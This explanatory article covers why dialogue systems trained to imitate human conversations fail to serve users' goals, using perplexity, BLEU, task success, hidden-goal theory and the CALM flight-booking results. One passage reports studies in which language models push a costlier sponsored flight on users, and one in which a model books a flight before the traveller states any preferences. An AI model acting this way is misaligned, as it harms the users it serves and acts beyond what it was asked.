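# Why dialogue systems trained on human conversations do not pursue their users' goals, and how goals can be added

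## What does a dialogue system learn from human conversations, and whose goals are at stake?

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in text or speech, such as a telephone booking line, a phone's voice assistant or a chatbot like ChatGPT. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, sort these programs by purpose. Chatbots mimic unstructured human conversation, while task-oriented systems converse to get a fixed job done, such as finding a restaurant or setting an alarm. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by reflecting patients' own sentences back to them. GUS, a task-oriented system from 1977, helped people plan trips.

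### Small talk and tasks

GUS worked from a frame, which is a form with slots for details such as the city of origin, the destination and the date. Early commercial systems that copied this design asked questions until every slot was full, then searched a database and reported the result. The design dominated the industry for more than thirty years, according to *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Around 2000, researchers at AT&T and Bell Laboratories began using reinforcement learning to teach the program what to ask and when. This method trains a program by trial and error, making choices that lead to a higher score, called the reward, more likely. The program needs a conversation partner to learn this way, and people are slow and expensive. Microsoft's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Goal-Oriented Dialogues* (2016) therefore used a model to play the customer.

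Small-talk researchers dropped the frames and slots and trained systems to map messages directly to replies, using as much recorded conversation as they could get. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with task systems, for which people had to design the states, actions and reward by hand in each new domain. That manual work is the main reason task systems stayed narrow. Small talk covers far more of the language, as *I love your chain mail!* (Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues, 2020) observes, but it lacks the clear measure of success that a booking provides.

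Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, have made the distinction between task-oriented and open conversation less sharp, since the same model can now chat and change a reservation. But *Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (2025) still lists combining the two as future work.

### From a recorded conversation to a training example

The system learns from a human-human corpus, a collection of recorded conversations between people. Each training example pairs an utterance, called the target, with everything before it in the conversation, called the context. Repeating this mechanically for later utterances produces more examples.

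*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) used two sources of training data: chats from an IT helpdesk, about 30 million tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Subtitles do not mark who is speaking, so the researchers assumed that each new sentence came from a new speaker. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) used 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit, where threads are plentiful but only loosely conversations. The model learned to produce each comment from the whole thread leading up to it.

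Training then adjusts the model so that it gives high probability to what people actually said next. Write $x$ for the context, $y$ for the recorded next utterance, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns each token a probability $p_\theta$. Over a corpus $D$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

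A recorded token adds about 0.7 to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Training a model to minimise this total is called imitation training, behavioural cloning or maximum-likelihood training. The total is calculated only from the words people said, so it does not measure how the conversation turned out.

A trained dialogue system still needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to say given the conversation so far. A generative system builds a reply token by token. It can take the most likely token each time, keep several promising partial replies and pick the best at the end (beam search), or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probability. This choice affects the quality of the replies. Roller and colleagues found that people judged very short replies dull and very long ones rambling,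 and that forcing a minimum length on beam search gave useful control over length.

A retrieval system scores every reply in a fixed list, typically all the replies in its training data, and returns the highest-scoring one. Training raises the score of the true next utterance and lowers the scores of replies taken from other conversations. The system therefore generates no new text, and every reply it returns was written by a person for some other purpose.

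### Perplexity, BLEU and task success

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. It is the imitation loss averaged over the $N$ tokens of a test set and then exponentiated:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Vinyals and Le's model reached a perplexity of 8 on the helpdesk chats and 17 on the subtitles, while an older kind of model that counts short word sequences reached 18 and 28. The 8 and the 17 can't be compared with each other because the two data sets used different vocabularies. Lower perplexity means only that a model predicts human wording better. It doesn't show how good the replies are as conversation, since Roller and colleagues report that two models with the same perplexity can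 give vastly different results when they use different methods of choosing words.

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences that a finished reply shares with a reference, which is whatever the person in the corpus said at that point. It suits conversation badly because replies with the same purpose can use different words. A travel agent could ask for a date with "what day in May did you want to travel?" or "which date suits you best?", and the two questions share only the word "you". *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) tested BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words, on Twitter conversations and technical support chats. The scores correlated very weakly with human judgement, if at all, and were close to zero for most pairs of replies.

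A deeper objection, which *DORA* (2021) states for task systems, is that the reference replies are just what somebody happened to write, not the best ones for reaching the user's goal.

Task success avoids the reference reply altogether. It is the share of conversations that end in the required outcome, such as the right flight being booked. How to check the outcome depends on the data. Much of the research uses MultiWOZ, a corpus of about 10,000 written conversations that Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, released with labels for the state of each task. In these conversations a tourist asks a clerk about hotels, trains, restaurants and the like. *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) sets out the usual scoring:

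- The Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last hotel or train that the system offered meets all the user's constraints.
- The Success rate also requires that the system supplied every detail the user needed, for instance a phone number.

Recent tests are stricter. In the airline task of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a system talks with a simulated customer while reading and changing a reservations database. It scores only if the database ends in exactly the state that the correct actions would have produced and the system has told the customer every required fact. A judging model records whether the system followed the airline's policy, but this does not affect the score, so what counts as success depends on who defines it.

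### A conversation as a series of decisions

Booking a flight takes several turns, and failing to ask a question early on can make a later offer unsuitable. Researchers who work on task systems therefore treat a conversation as a decision process. Snell, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe this approach for flight booking in *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*.

At each turn the conversation is in some state, which consists of everything said so far, the table of available flights and the particular flight that the customer wants. The system has access to the conversation and the table but not to the customer's wish, a gap that turns out to matter a good deal for why imitation fails. The system's action is a whole utterance. The customer's reply then moves the conversation into a new state. At the end the system receives a reward of 1 if it booked the right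 flight and 0 if it did not, and all earlier turns earn 0. The aim is to find a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at turn $t$, $a_t$ the system's utterance, $R$ the reward, $T$ the last turn and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over customers and their replies. The discount $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Set it to 1 and the sum is 1 for every successful conversation and 0 for every failed one, so that its average is simply the probability of success. The formula and the task success rate are then the same quantity.

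A language model trained on whole conversations learns to predict both sides. Its predictions of the agent's utterances form a policy, and its predictions of the customer's utterances form a model of how customers respond. Imitation training fits both to the recorded conversations without using $R$.

Designers choose the reward $R$, and it does not have to be about a task. Li and colleagues, who worked on small talk, rewarded each turn for being easy to answer, adding something new and following from what came before.

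### Three goals in one booking

Jurafsky and Martin reproduce part of a telephone call between a human travel agent and a client in Pittsburgh. When the agent asked which day in May the client wanted to travel, the client mentioned a meeting in Seattle from the 12th to the 15th instead of naming a day. The agent listed the non-stop flights, and the client took the 5:55 pm on the 11th. The client wanted to be in Seattle before the meeting, preferably without changing planes, and this is the *recorded speaker's goal*. The transcript contains traces of this goal, but nobody wrote it down.

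Suppose that a company trains a system on calls like this one, and a student types that she needs to get from Pittsburgh to Seattle in May. She doesn't mention her *user's goal*, which is to get the lowest fare, even if she has to change planes twice. The company earns a commission from one airline and has instructed the system to favour it. Selling that airline's seats is the *assigned goal*, the outcome that designers tell or train a system to bring about. Offering the student an early-evening non-stop would copy what suited the client on the telephone, while pushing that airline's $1,300 ticket would suit the company. A question about her budget or a list sorted by price would serve her best.

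A company's instructions can easily bring a dialogue system into conflict with the customer's interests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 language models a choice between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, and suggested, but did not order, that they prioritise the sponsors. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, with rates ranging from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment and found average rates of 47% across ten open-weight models and 53% across two from OpenAI. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and zero, respectively. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the two experiments, so the exact rates are out of date, but the conflict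 does not depend on them because it comes from the instructions.

A system can also fail a user when no sponsor is involved. In one test conversation from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a traveller wanted the cheapest flight from New York to Los Angeles that met certain preferences, including American Airlines and lounge access. Although its assigned goal was to serve the user, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recorded a $280 Southwest flight in its first reply, before the traveller had stated any of these preferences, and the booking system did not allow it to undo the choice.

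Corpora differ in how much they record about speakers' goals. The people who played tourists for MultiWOZ were given written goals, although they could change them during the conversation, as *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) explains. These goals make MultiWOZ unusual and convenient, because a program can check each conversation against its goal. Film subtitles and Reddit threads come with no written goals.

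### Two meanings of "multi-user"

Prabhumoye and colleagues work in LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game. They describe it as multi-user, meaning that many characters share one world, where they talk, act and can each pursue their own goal. A knight who wants a servant to fetch his armour has to consider what the servant will do, but he is pursuing his own goal rather than the servant's.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "principal" for a person on whose behalf a system acts and whose wishes count in their own right. It considers a single assistant that serves several principals at once, such as a manager and an engineer who send it conflicting instructions. The assistant has to weigh the engineer's wishes, not just treat them as a fact about its surroundings, and it may also have to keep one person's information from the other.

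A dialogue with several human speakers can still have only one principal. *Multi-User MultiWOZ* (2023) replaces each of the tourist's utterances in MultiWOZ with a short chat between two people, written to lead to the same request and the same reply from the system. The two may deliberate and joke, but they share one goal by the time the system answers.

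## Why does predicting the next utterance not amount to pursuing a goal?

Suppose a travel agency keeps a card for each customer that shows whether they want the cheapest flight or the earliest one. 70% want the cheapest and 30% the earliest. When a customer calls to ask for a flight to Seattle on Friday, the clerk checks the card and always names the right flight. The agency then trains a dialogue system on transcripts of the calls, which don't include the information on the cards.

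These clerks never fail, so the system learns from flawless conversations. If it samples its replies according to their probability, it will still offer 42% of customers the wrong flight.

### The loss ignores the outcome

Imitation training raises the probability of the recorded words. At the point where the clerk names a flight, let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to "the cheapest" and $1-q$ the probability that it gives to "the earliest". Averaged over the recorded calls, the loss on this choice is

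$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at $q = 0.7$. A system that samples from this model says "the cheapest" in 70% of calls and is right in 70% of those. It says "the earliest" in the other 30% and is right in 30% of those. Its success rate is therefore $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$.

A model with $q = 0.99$ has a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, yet it names the right flight in almost 70% of calls. Asking each customer which flight she prefers would bring success close to 100%, but a system that always asked would have the highest loss, because it would give almost no probability to what the clerks said. Training therefore favours the system that books the most wrong flights.

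Imitation training also takes no account of results in bargaining. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses recorded negotiations over 6,682 advertisements from the classified-ads site Craigslist. To train a seller by reinforcement learning, it sets a reward of ten times the sale price divided by the list price, and a penalty of 20 if the negotiation ends in a rejected offer. Imitation training uses neither number, so the system is trained to reproduce the transcript whether the seller gets the full price or the buyer walks away.

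### An average over hidden goals

The figure of 0.7 comes from a general rule. Write $h$ for the conversation so far, $u$ for the next utterance and $g$ for the goal that the recorded customer had. A model that fits the transcripts perfectly, without access to $g$, gives the next utterance the probability

$$p(u \mid h) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid h)\, p(u \mid h, g).$$

Each term multiplies how common a goal was among customers who had reached this point by how often clerks said $u$ to customers with that goal. For "the cheapest", the sum is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$. No clerk behaved like this mixture, since each had a card and followed it. More transcripts would only make the estimate of 0.7 more exact. Language models can improve on this by picking up some of the hints in the conversation. If a caller mentions a tight budget and the probability of "cheapest" rises to 0.95, sampling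 succeeds in about 90% of such calls.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that, for any learner imitating a better-informed teacher, the best fit is the teacher's behaviour averaged over all the situations that look alike to the learner. The result can be much worse than learning without a teacher. One of their examples has four doors. The first gives 1 point but needs a code, which a learner could find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each. The teacher knows which is which, so it always opens the 2-point door and never tries the code. The imitator therefore never tries the code either. It picks among the other three doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average.

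Always taking the most likely reply instead of sampling raises the agency's success rate from 58% to 70%. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) gives a similar case with two doors, in which the imitating student guesses and earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1. Picking the most common reply is still a crude remedy. If the wrong flight makes a customer who wanted the earliest one miss a job interview, but makes a customer who wanted the cheapest one overpay by only $20, then the most common reply is the wrong one to give everybody, and this can't be learned from the word counts in the transcripts.

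The best policy is to ask, but the transcripts contain no examples of asking. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a tiger behind one door and gold behind another. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening at the doors first. An expert who knows where the tiger is never listens, so an imitator doesn't either. The imitator has to guess and averages −45, while someone who listened with perfect hearing would get 9 (both figures ignore the discount on later rewards).

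Real clerks do ask questions, as the travel agent did when she asked which day in May her client would fly. A system that imitates clerks learns to ask too, but only about as often as the clerks needed to. It needs to ask more often, because it lacks information that the clerks had. Suppose that a tenth of the agency's callers were new and had no card, and that the clerks asked those callers what they wanted. The system would then ask one caller in ten, more or less at random, and its success rate would rise from 58% to 62%.

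Having the clerk on hand during training doesn't solve this either. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts for itself and the teacher says what it would have done in the same position. *RAIL* (2026) tested DAgger on simulated control tasks with a teacher that had private information. DAgger did better than plain imitation because the learner also got advice on situations its own mistakes had led to, but the mismatch in information remained. Similarly, a clerk who can see the card would correct "the earliest" to "the cheapest" but would never suggest asking a question.

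A related problem affects the training of reasoning models. In some forms of self-distillation, one copy of a language model receives extra information, such as part of a problem's solution, and teaches a student copy that lacks it. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a test in which such information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms, because the student learned to skip a reasoning stage it needed. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the method can suppress a model's expressions of uncertainty. In reasoning, those expressions play roughly the role that the unasked question would have played at the agency.

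### The imitation ceiling

So far the clerks have been perfect. Suppose now that the system can read the cards, but the transcripts come equally from three clerks who name the right flight in 95%, 80% and 50% of calls. A model that fits all the transcripts and samples its replies will be right in 75% of calls, the clerks' average, because it learned to reproduce the failed calls too.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, state this as a theorem. If $k$ experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ contribute equally to the data in every situation, the model $\hat f$ with the lowest loss is the average of the experts, and its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

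$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i).$$

Sampling from such a model can never beat the best expert. Verma and colleagues write that supervised learning does not let dialogue agents exceed human performance at all, which is too strong because the theorem only covers sampling. A system can also sharpen the model's probabilities before it chooses, by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the system almost always takes the most likely option. Choosing this way amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which cancels mistakes that different people make in different places.

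Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models to predict the next move in online games between people, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from, which the researchers attributed to less diversity in its data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways a model can surpass the people it learns from. It can draw on different specialists if each mostly keeps to their own subject, and it can combine their knowledge if the data are varied enough.

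If the system can read the cards, a vote among the three clerks would raise it from 75% to 100%, provided that they don't make the same errors. If all three tended to push a partner airline, the system would still push it after a vote. If the system can't read the cards, voting raises it only to 70%, because none of the clerks ever asked, so asking can't win the vote.

One could also label each recorded conversation with its outcome and have the model predict what a speaker would say *given that the conversation succeeds*. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong in a small card game. A player chooses a heart or a diamond three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart,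 so a model that imitates winners will usually start with a heart too. It avoids the better opening because most random players who start with a diamond choose a heart later and lose. Retraining the model repeatedly on its own successful games removes the error in the limit. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model playing first from 0.71 to 0.83.

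### Taking one's own words as evidence

By the second turn of a conversation, the system's own words are part of the context. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the trouble this causes through a puzzle called prize-or-frog. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert gets a tip about where the prize is and opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not the tip.

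The model's inferences are correct as long as it only predicts what the expert will do. When the expert opens box 1, the model can infer that the prize is in box 1, because experts always choose correctly. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no tip, so it picks a box at random, say box 2. If it treats this choice in the same way as the expert's, it infers with certainty that the prize is in box 2, although the true chance is one half. It would have been just as certain about box 1 if it had picked that box.

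Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, and they locate it in a single factor of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens next. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1 over all possible values of $\theta$. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

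and

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

The first line conditions on the action, which is correct when an expert who knew $\theta$ chose it. The second line treats the action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which means that whoever chose it did not know $\theta$. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ then drops out, so only the consequences of the action count as evidence about $\theta$.

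At the agency, $\theta$ is what the customer wants. Suppose that the system happens to say "the earliest flight". Before the customer has answered, conditioning gives

$$P(\text{earliest} \mid a) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0} = 1,$$

although the system has learned nothing about her. Treated as an intervention, its remark leaves the probability at 0.3, where it belongs.

If the clerks are never wrong, the system becomes certain that the customer wants the earliest flight, and nothing the customer says can change that. If the clerks are wrong 5% of the time, the probability goes to 89% instead of 100%. Suppose the customer then asks "Is there anything cheaper?", a question four times as likely from people who want the cheapest flight. The system still gives the earliest flight a probability of 67%, when the correct figure is 10%, and would probably keep recommending it.

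Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a gambling task, in which an expert usually picks the best of five slot-machine arms and the imitator doesn't know which arm that is. In two of three runs, the imitator that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong arm, and in one of these it chose that arm 19 times out of 20. The imitator that treated its choices as interventions tried several arms and ended up mostly on the best one in all three runs. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar task, run for 2,000 steps with 100 trials at each setting. Where plain imitation failed, the learner picked an arm at random and repeated it, whatever feedback it got. Small changes in how noisy the feedback was, or how often the expert erred, could determine whether it failed. Failure was less common with error-prone experts,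 which fits the formula, in which an unreliable expert's choice is weaker evidence about $\theta$.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write down an author's name usually know it, so once the name is in the text, the model's best prediction is more text that treats Maxwell as the author.

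### When the delusion goes away, and how to remove it

Self-delusion matters when the customer's goal stays hidden or ambiguous. If the customer opens with "I need the cheapest flight to Seattle", the system has nothing left to infer about the goal from its own reply, and the two formulas give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little wherever the observations are informative enough about the task and the expert's intentions.

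For those cases they propose *counterfactual teaching*, which needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and takes part in the training:

1. The learner assigns probabilities to the possible replies, draws one and says it.
2. The expert reveals what she would have said at that point, and the learner's loss depends on how much probability it gave to her reply.
3. The conversation continues from what the learner said, and the learner also trains on predicting the customer's response.

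The learner sampled its replies without seeing the card, so its words in these conversations carry no information about the customer. Training on these conversations teaches it the second formula. The resulting system would offer a flight, take in the customer's objection and change its offer, which is better than insisting on the first one. It would still not ask before offering, because the expert can see the customer's card and so never demonstrates asking.

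Recorded calls can't replace the expert. Suppose the clerk in a recording said "the cheapest" and the learner says "the earliest". The recording doesn't contain this customer's answer to "the earliest". If the learner switches to a call in which the clerk did say "the earliest", the customer in that call wanted the earliest flight, and the delusion returns. The difficulty remains even if the data contain every possible conversation. Ortega and colleagues left the problem open and concluded that any solution needs assumptions about what the hidden factors are.

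Another option is to train the model on its own attempts. Douglas and colleagues first trained a small model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. The positions of the last five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The researchers then retrained the model on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. It became much better at predicting whether its guesses had worked, and its overconfidence that it had opened the lock fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means no overconfidence. But it was still guessing, and its rate of finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

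### Signs of it in recent assistants

Modern assistants get a lot of training beyond imitation, including reinforcement learning, so the argument about pure predictors doesn't automatically apply to them. But they do have trouble with their own earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 729 replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in real conversations, and it flagged 14% for carrying over something inappropriate from an earlier reply. The most common fault was sticking to an earlier reading of the task after the user had corrected it or added details. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answers again, the fault disappeared in all 96 cases they tried. A few of the answers might have been free of it on any second attempt, but it's unlikely that all of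 them would have been.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) puts the effect as an inequality. With $U$ for the user's messages and $A$ for the assistant's,

$$p(\text{correct} \mid U, A) < p(\text{correct} \mid U)$$

on average, when the user's messages are enough to define the task. The proposed repair comes close to the second of Ortega and colleagues' formulas. A separate model works out what the user wants from the user's messages alone, and the assistant continues from that summary. On difficult programming tasks that a simulated user revealed bit by bit, this raised accuracy from 16% to 64%. Letting the separate model read the assistant's replies could make matters worse than no repair at all, and telling it to ignore them didn't close the gap. The method has a clear limit. When assistants used tools, the results of earlier steps existed only on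 the assistant's side of the conversation, and no version of the repair beat leaving the whole conversation in place.

These findings fit self-delusion, but they don't prove that hidden goals are the cause, because errors also lead to more errors in tasks where nothing is hidden. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes in a long mechanical task when their context included their earlier mistakes, and that showing them only the most recent turns helped. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises that work, larger models were no less prone to this effect, but letting models reason before answering removed it.

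A model can discount its own words only if it can tell them from other people's. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that it can, to some degree, after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave Llama-3.1-70B its own answers and answers from other models. The assistant version was markedly more certain about the next word in its own text, while the version trained only on prediction showed almost no difference. Greater certainty about one's own text is compatible with either formula, so the result shows that the necessary information is present but not how models use it.

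### Where imitation is enough

Suppose that every caller states her wish at the start and that every clerk is an expert. Then only one goal is compatible with the conversation, so the sum over goals has a single term and $p(u \mid h) = p(u \mid h, g)$. A model that fits the transcripts names the right flight almost every time, if it also uses the table of available flights, which Snell and colleagues found language models can fail to do. Its replies are goal-directed in every sense that matters to the customer, even though the training never measured success.

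Theory supports this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that when an expert always acts the same way in the same situation, imitation with the usual logarithmic loss has performance guarantees, and the amount of data needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. These guarantees assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. The agency's system can't, because the policy depends on a card it can't read. But some hidden information is harmless. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test, based on a diagram of what influences what, for whether a learner can match an expert who sees more than it does.

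Even in the favourable case, the system's replies serve only the goals that the recorded clerks served. If the agency later wants to fill seats on half-empty flights, a system trained on the old transcripts will still offer whatever flight the caller asks for.

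## Can a system sound human and still fail at the task?

The travel agency's system went wrong because its clerks could read cards that it could not. That problem does not arise in *AirDialogue* (Wei, Le and colleagues, 2018), a corpus of 402,038 flight-booking conversations between pairs of workers, one playing an airline's customer and the other its agent. The customer had 12 travel requirements, including airports, dates, price and connections. The agent had a table of 30 flights and a note of whether the customer already had a reservation, but had to learn the requirements by talking to the customer. The transcript therefore contains everything the agent knew about the customer's wishes, so a dialogue system can learn from it.

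At the end of each conversation, the agent entered the customer's name, the chosen flight and one of five outcomes, such as "booked" or "no flight found", and a program compared these with the correct answer. All three were right in 88.5% of the conversations. The agents had an advantage over a language model because they had a search tool that returned the cheapest flights meeting the conditions they typed in. A model trained on the transcripts has to learn from the results alone how to filter 30 flights by up to 12 conditions.

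An early example is Wei and colleagues' own model, which named the right flight every time after reading a recorded conversation to the end. When it had to hold the conversation itself, with another model playing the customer, it chose the right flight in only 1.6% of cases. The perfect score probably came from copying, since most of the recorded conversations mention the flight number, as Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *AirConcierge* (2020). On a second set of conversations, which a program had generated from templates, the model reached a perplexity of 1.08, close to perfect prediction, but found the right flight only 4% of the time.

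### The same model with and without a task

Snell and colleagues made the cleanest early measurement of the gap in 2022. Their result is dated, because they used GPT-2 small, a language model with only 124 million parameters. They trained one version only to imitate recorded conversations, with the flight table as part of its input. Those conversations were all successful, so it had no failed bookings to copy. Another version, CALM (context-aware language modelling), also received training aimed at the task. Both versions talked to the same simulated customer, a third copy of GPT-2 small trained on the customers' side of the corpus. Chen and colleagues' system AirConcierge, which turns the customer's requests into a database query, was tested the same way.

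| System | Perplexity (lower is closer to human wording) | BLEU (higher is closer) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 1.59 | 35.75 | 38% |
| CALM | 1.63 | 32.88 | 88% |
| AirConcierge | not reported | 27.75 | 81% |
| Human workers | – | – | 88% |

Anyone choosing between the first two by their likeness to human wording would have picked the one that failed most of its customers.

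Even the 38% overstates how well the plain model did. It got every name right, handled every cancellation and nearly always recognised when a customer had no reservation to change or cancel. But when the correct outcome was a booking, it booked the right flight only 6% of the time. The wrong flights it booked met 71% of the customer's requirements on average, but many of those requirements were easy to meet, since about nine in ten customers would accept any class or departure time.

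The match between CALM and the human workers is only rough evidence that they perform equally well, because the workers talked to people and CALM talked to a model. Snell and colleagues found that their simulated customer alone raised some earlier systems' success by more than 8 percentage points. Wei and colleagues also report a second score that gives partial credit for the name, flight and outcome, and people reach 93% on it. The comparison between 38% and 88% is more reliable because both systems faced the same customer.

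A system's likeness to human speech, as measured by BLEU, can rise or fall as its task success improves, so a change in BLEU is a poor guide to success. AirConcierge beat Wei and colleagues' model, which was trained to imitate human conversations, on both measures. Its BLEU was 33 rather than 23, and its share of correct flights was 72% rather than 1%. When Wei and colleagues trained their model further by reinforcement learning, its overall success score rose from 3% to 10% while BLEU fell from 23 to 19.

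### Five bits in a hundred

Snell and colleagues argue that the failure occurs because the choice of flight contributes little to the loss. A model can greatly lower its loss by learning to predict the greetings, dates, confirmations and thanks in a booking conversation. Learning how the requirements and the table determine the flight lowers the loss only slightly more, so training does little to make the model use the table.

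A rough calculation shows how slight the incentive is. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount in a fair coin toss. At a perplexity of 1.59, each token carries $\log_2 1.59 \approx 0.67$ bits on average. Wei and colleagues' conversations average 115 words, so assume 150 tokens. The agent has 31 options, the 30 flights and "no flight found". Then

$$150 \times \log_2 1.59 \approx 100 \text{ bits for the whole conversation}, \qquad \log_2 31 \approx 5 \text{ bits for the choice}.$$

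The choice of flight, on which the whole task depends, makes up at most a twentieth of what the model is trained to predict. If the model went from a blind guess to certainty about the flight and nothing else changed, its perplexity would fall only from 1.59 to about 1.55. CALM's perplexity of 1.63 amounts to about 106 bits on the same assumption, so slightly worse predictions of the other words were enough to hide a far better choice of flight.

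BLEU has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that offers flight 1011 when the correct one is 1012. The sentence differs from the human agent's by only one word, but the customer is booked on the wrong flight.

In the travel agency example, the model with the lowest possible loss was a bad clerk, but here such a model would have to choose as the successful agents did. A larger model or more training could therefore close much of the gap without any change to the loss function. Some of the gap would remain, because customers often didn't state their price limit. A network that Snell and colleagues trained to infer the requirements from finished conversations got the price right only 37% of the time.

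### Making the flight count

CALM's training adds three things to imitation. The first is swapping flight tables. Snell and colleagues took a recorded conversation and generated new tables until they found one for which the agent's final action was correct. This turned failed conversations into examples of success and let successful ones be reused with many different tables. The swap is valid because the customer never saw the table, so nothing she said depended on it. Changing her requirements instead would produce conversations in which she asks for one thing and wants another. The method would also mislead in bargaining, where raising the value of whatever the agent got would give it credit for its partner's decisions.

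The second addition is an extra loss on the choice itself. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the imitation loss, $f^*$ for the flight chosen in the conversation (or "none"), $\tau$ for the conversation and $c$ for the table. Training then minimises, averaged over the data,

$$\mathcal{L} - \beta \log p(f^* \mid \tau, c),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the choice counts. The five bits now have a weight of their own and no longer compete with the greetings.

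The third is training on tables before any conversation. The 4 million training examples each contained a table, a list of requirements and the correct action. The model suddenly began to learn the task after about 2 million examples and needed roughly 2 million more to become proficient.

Removing the extra loss cut CALM's success from 88% to 78%, and removing the swapped tables cut it to 66%. Removing the table practice cut it to 39%, one point above plain imitation, even with the other two remedies still in place. Much of the 50-point gap between CALM and plain imitation therefore came from an inability to look things up in a table. This is a different problem from having no goal, because a model trained to make the right booking could still fail without that skill.

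Snell and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't change the trained model. Before each reply, the model plays both sides of the conversation to write 32 complete simulated continuations, called rollouts. A scorer estimates which of them end in a correct booking, and the system uses the first line of the best one. Researchers had earlier used this procedure in negotiation. It raised the plain model's success rate from 38% to 74% and CALM's from 88% to 90%. Snell and colleagues suspect that the simulated customer's own mistakes limit further improvement.

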